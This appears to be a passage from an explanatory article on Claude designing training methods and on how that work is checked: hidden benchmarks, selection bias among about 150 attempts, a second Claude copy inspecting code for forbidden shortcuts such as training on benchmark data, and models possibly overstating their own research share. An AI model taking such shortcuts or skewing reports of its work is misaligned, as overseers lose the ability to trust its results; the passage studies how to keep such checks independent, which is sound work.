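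Claude never saw the test questions, or any part of one further benchmark for each behaviour. On all ten hidden benchmarks, the method with the highest score did better than no training. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When Chen and colleagues let Claude optimise for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others, which suggests that the variety of the tests mattered.

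Claude's best methods also beat the best proposals from experienced researchers on all seven behaviours for which people had submitted ideas. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a fair comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Claude's figure was also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved each score by three points, we would expect the top score to be about eight points too high. Testing on the hidden benchmark avoids this error because the benchmark wasn't used to choose the top-scoring method.

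Much of this evaluation was independent of Claude. Other organisations had made the models that Claude was trying to improve, the benchmarks were public, and the operating system prevented Claude from accessing the hidden data. But another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 inspected the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data. That copy may miss a shortcut that the first copy didn't recognise when writing the code. Knight and Leveson's programmers made overlapping mistakes even though they were different people working separately.

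The researchers also used Petri, an automated audit that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The improvements mostly held up, even though nobody had selected the methods by their Petri results. Anthropic cautions that such audits only approximate real-world behaviour, and it did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. That gap is important because the process is meant to run repeatedly, and a later round of training could undo the benefits of an earlier one.

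A developer may also want to know what share of its research its models lead. Suppose it asks the models to estimate this share, and their estimate rises from 5 to 20 per cent in a year. The models may overestimate their own contribution, or underestimate how much work people do that isn't in the records the models can read. If the bias stayed the same all year, the rise would still be evidence that the models' share had grown, even if 20 per cent was too high.

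People could check the ratings by judging a random sample themselves. A sample of 400 pieces of work would usually give an estimate within about four points of what they would get by judging everything. But the ratings cover only who leads the work, so even accurate ratings wouldn't show whether the work is good or whether the models it produces are safe.

Surveying staff is not an easy substitute. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines an Anthropic risk report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from similar surveys. METR also thinks the report overlooks the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. Measuring how much research the models lead could help people notice such a speedup, provided that someone other than the models can check the measurement.

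Independent checking is becoming harder to keep up. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, from June 2026, Claude produces so much code that human review now limits how fast Anthropic can work. For example, if a project took 80 hours of writing and 20 of review, and Claude made the writing ten times faster, the project would take 28 hours, 20 of them human review. Having Claude review the code too would save more time, but Claude would be likely to miss the same mistakes in review that it missed when writing.
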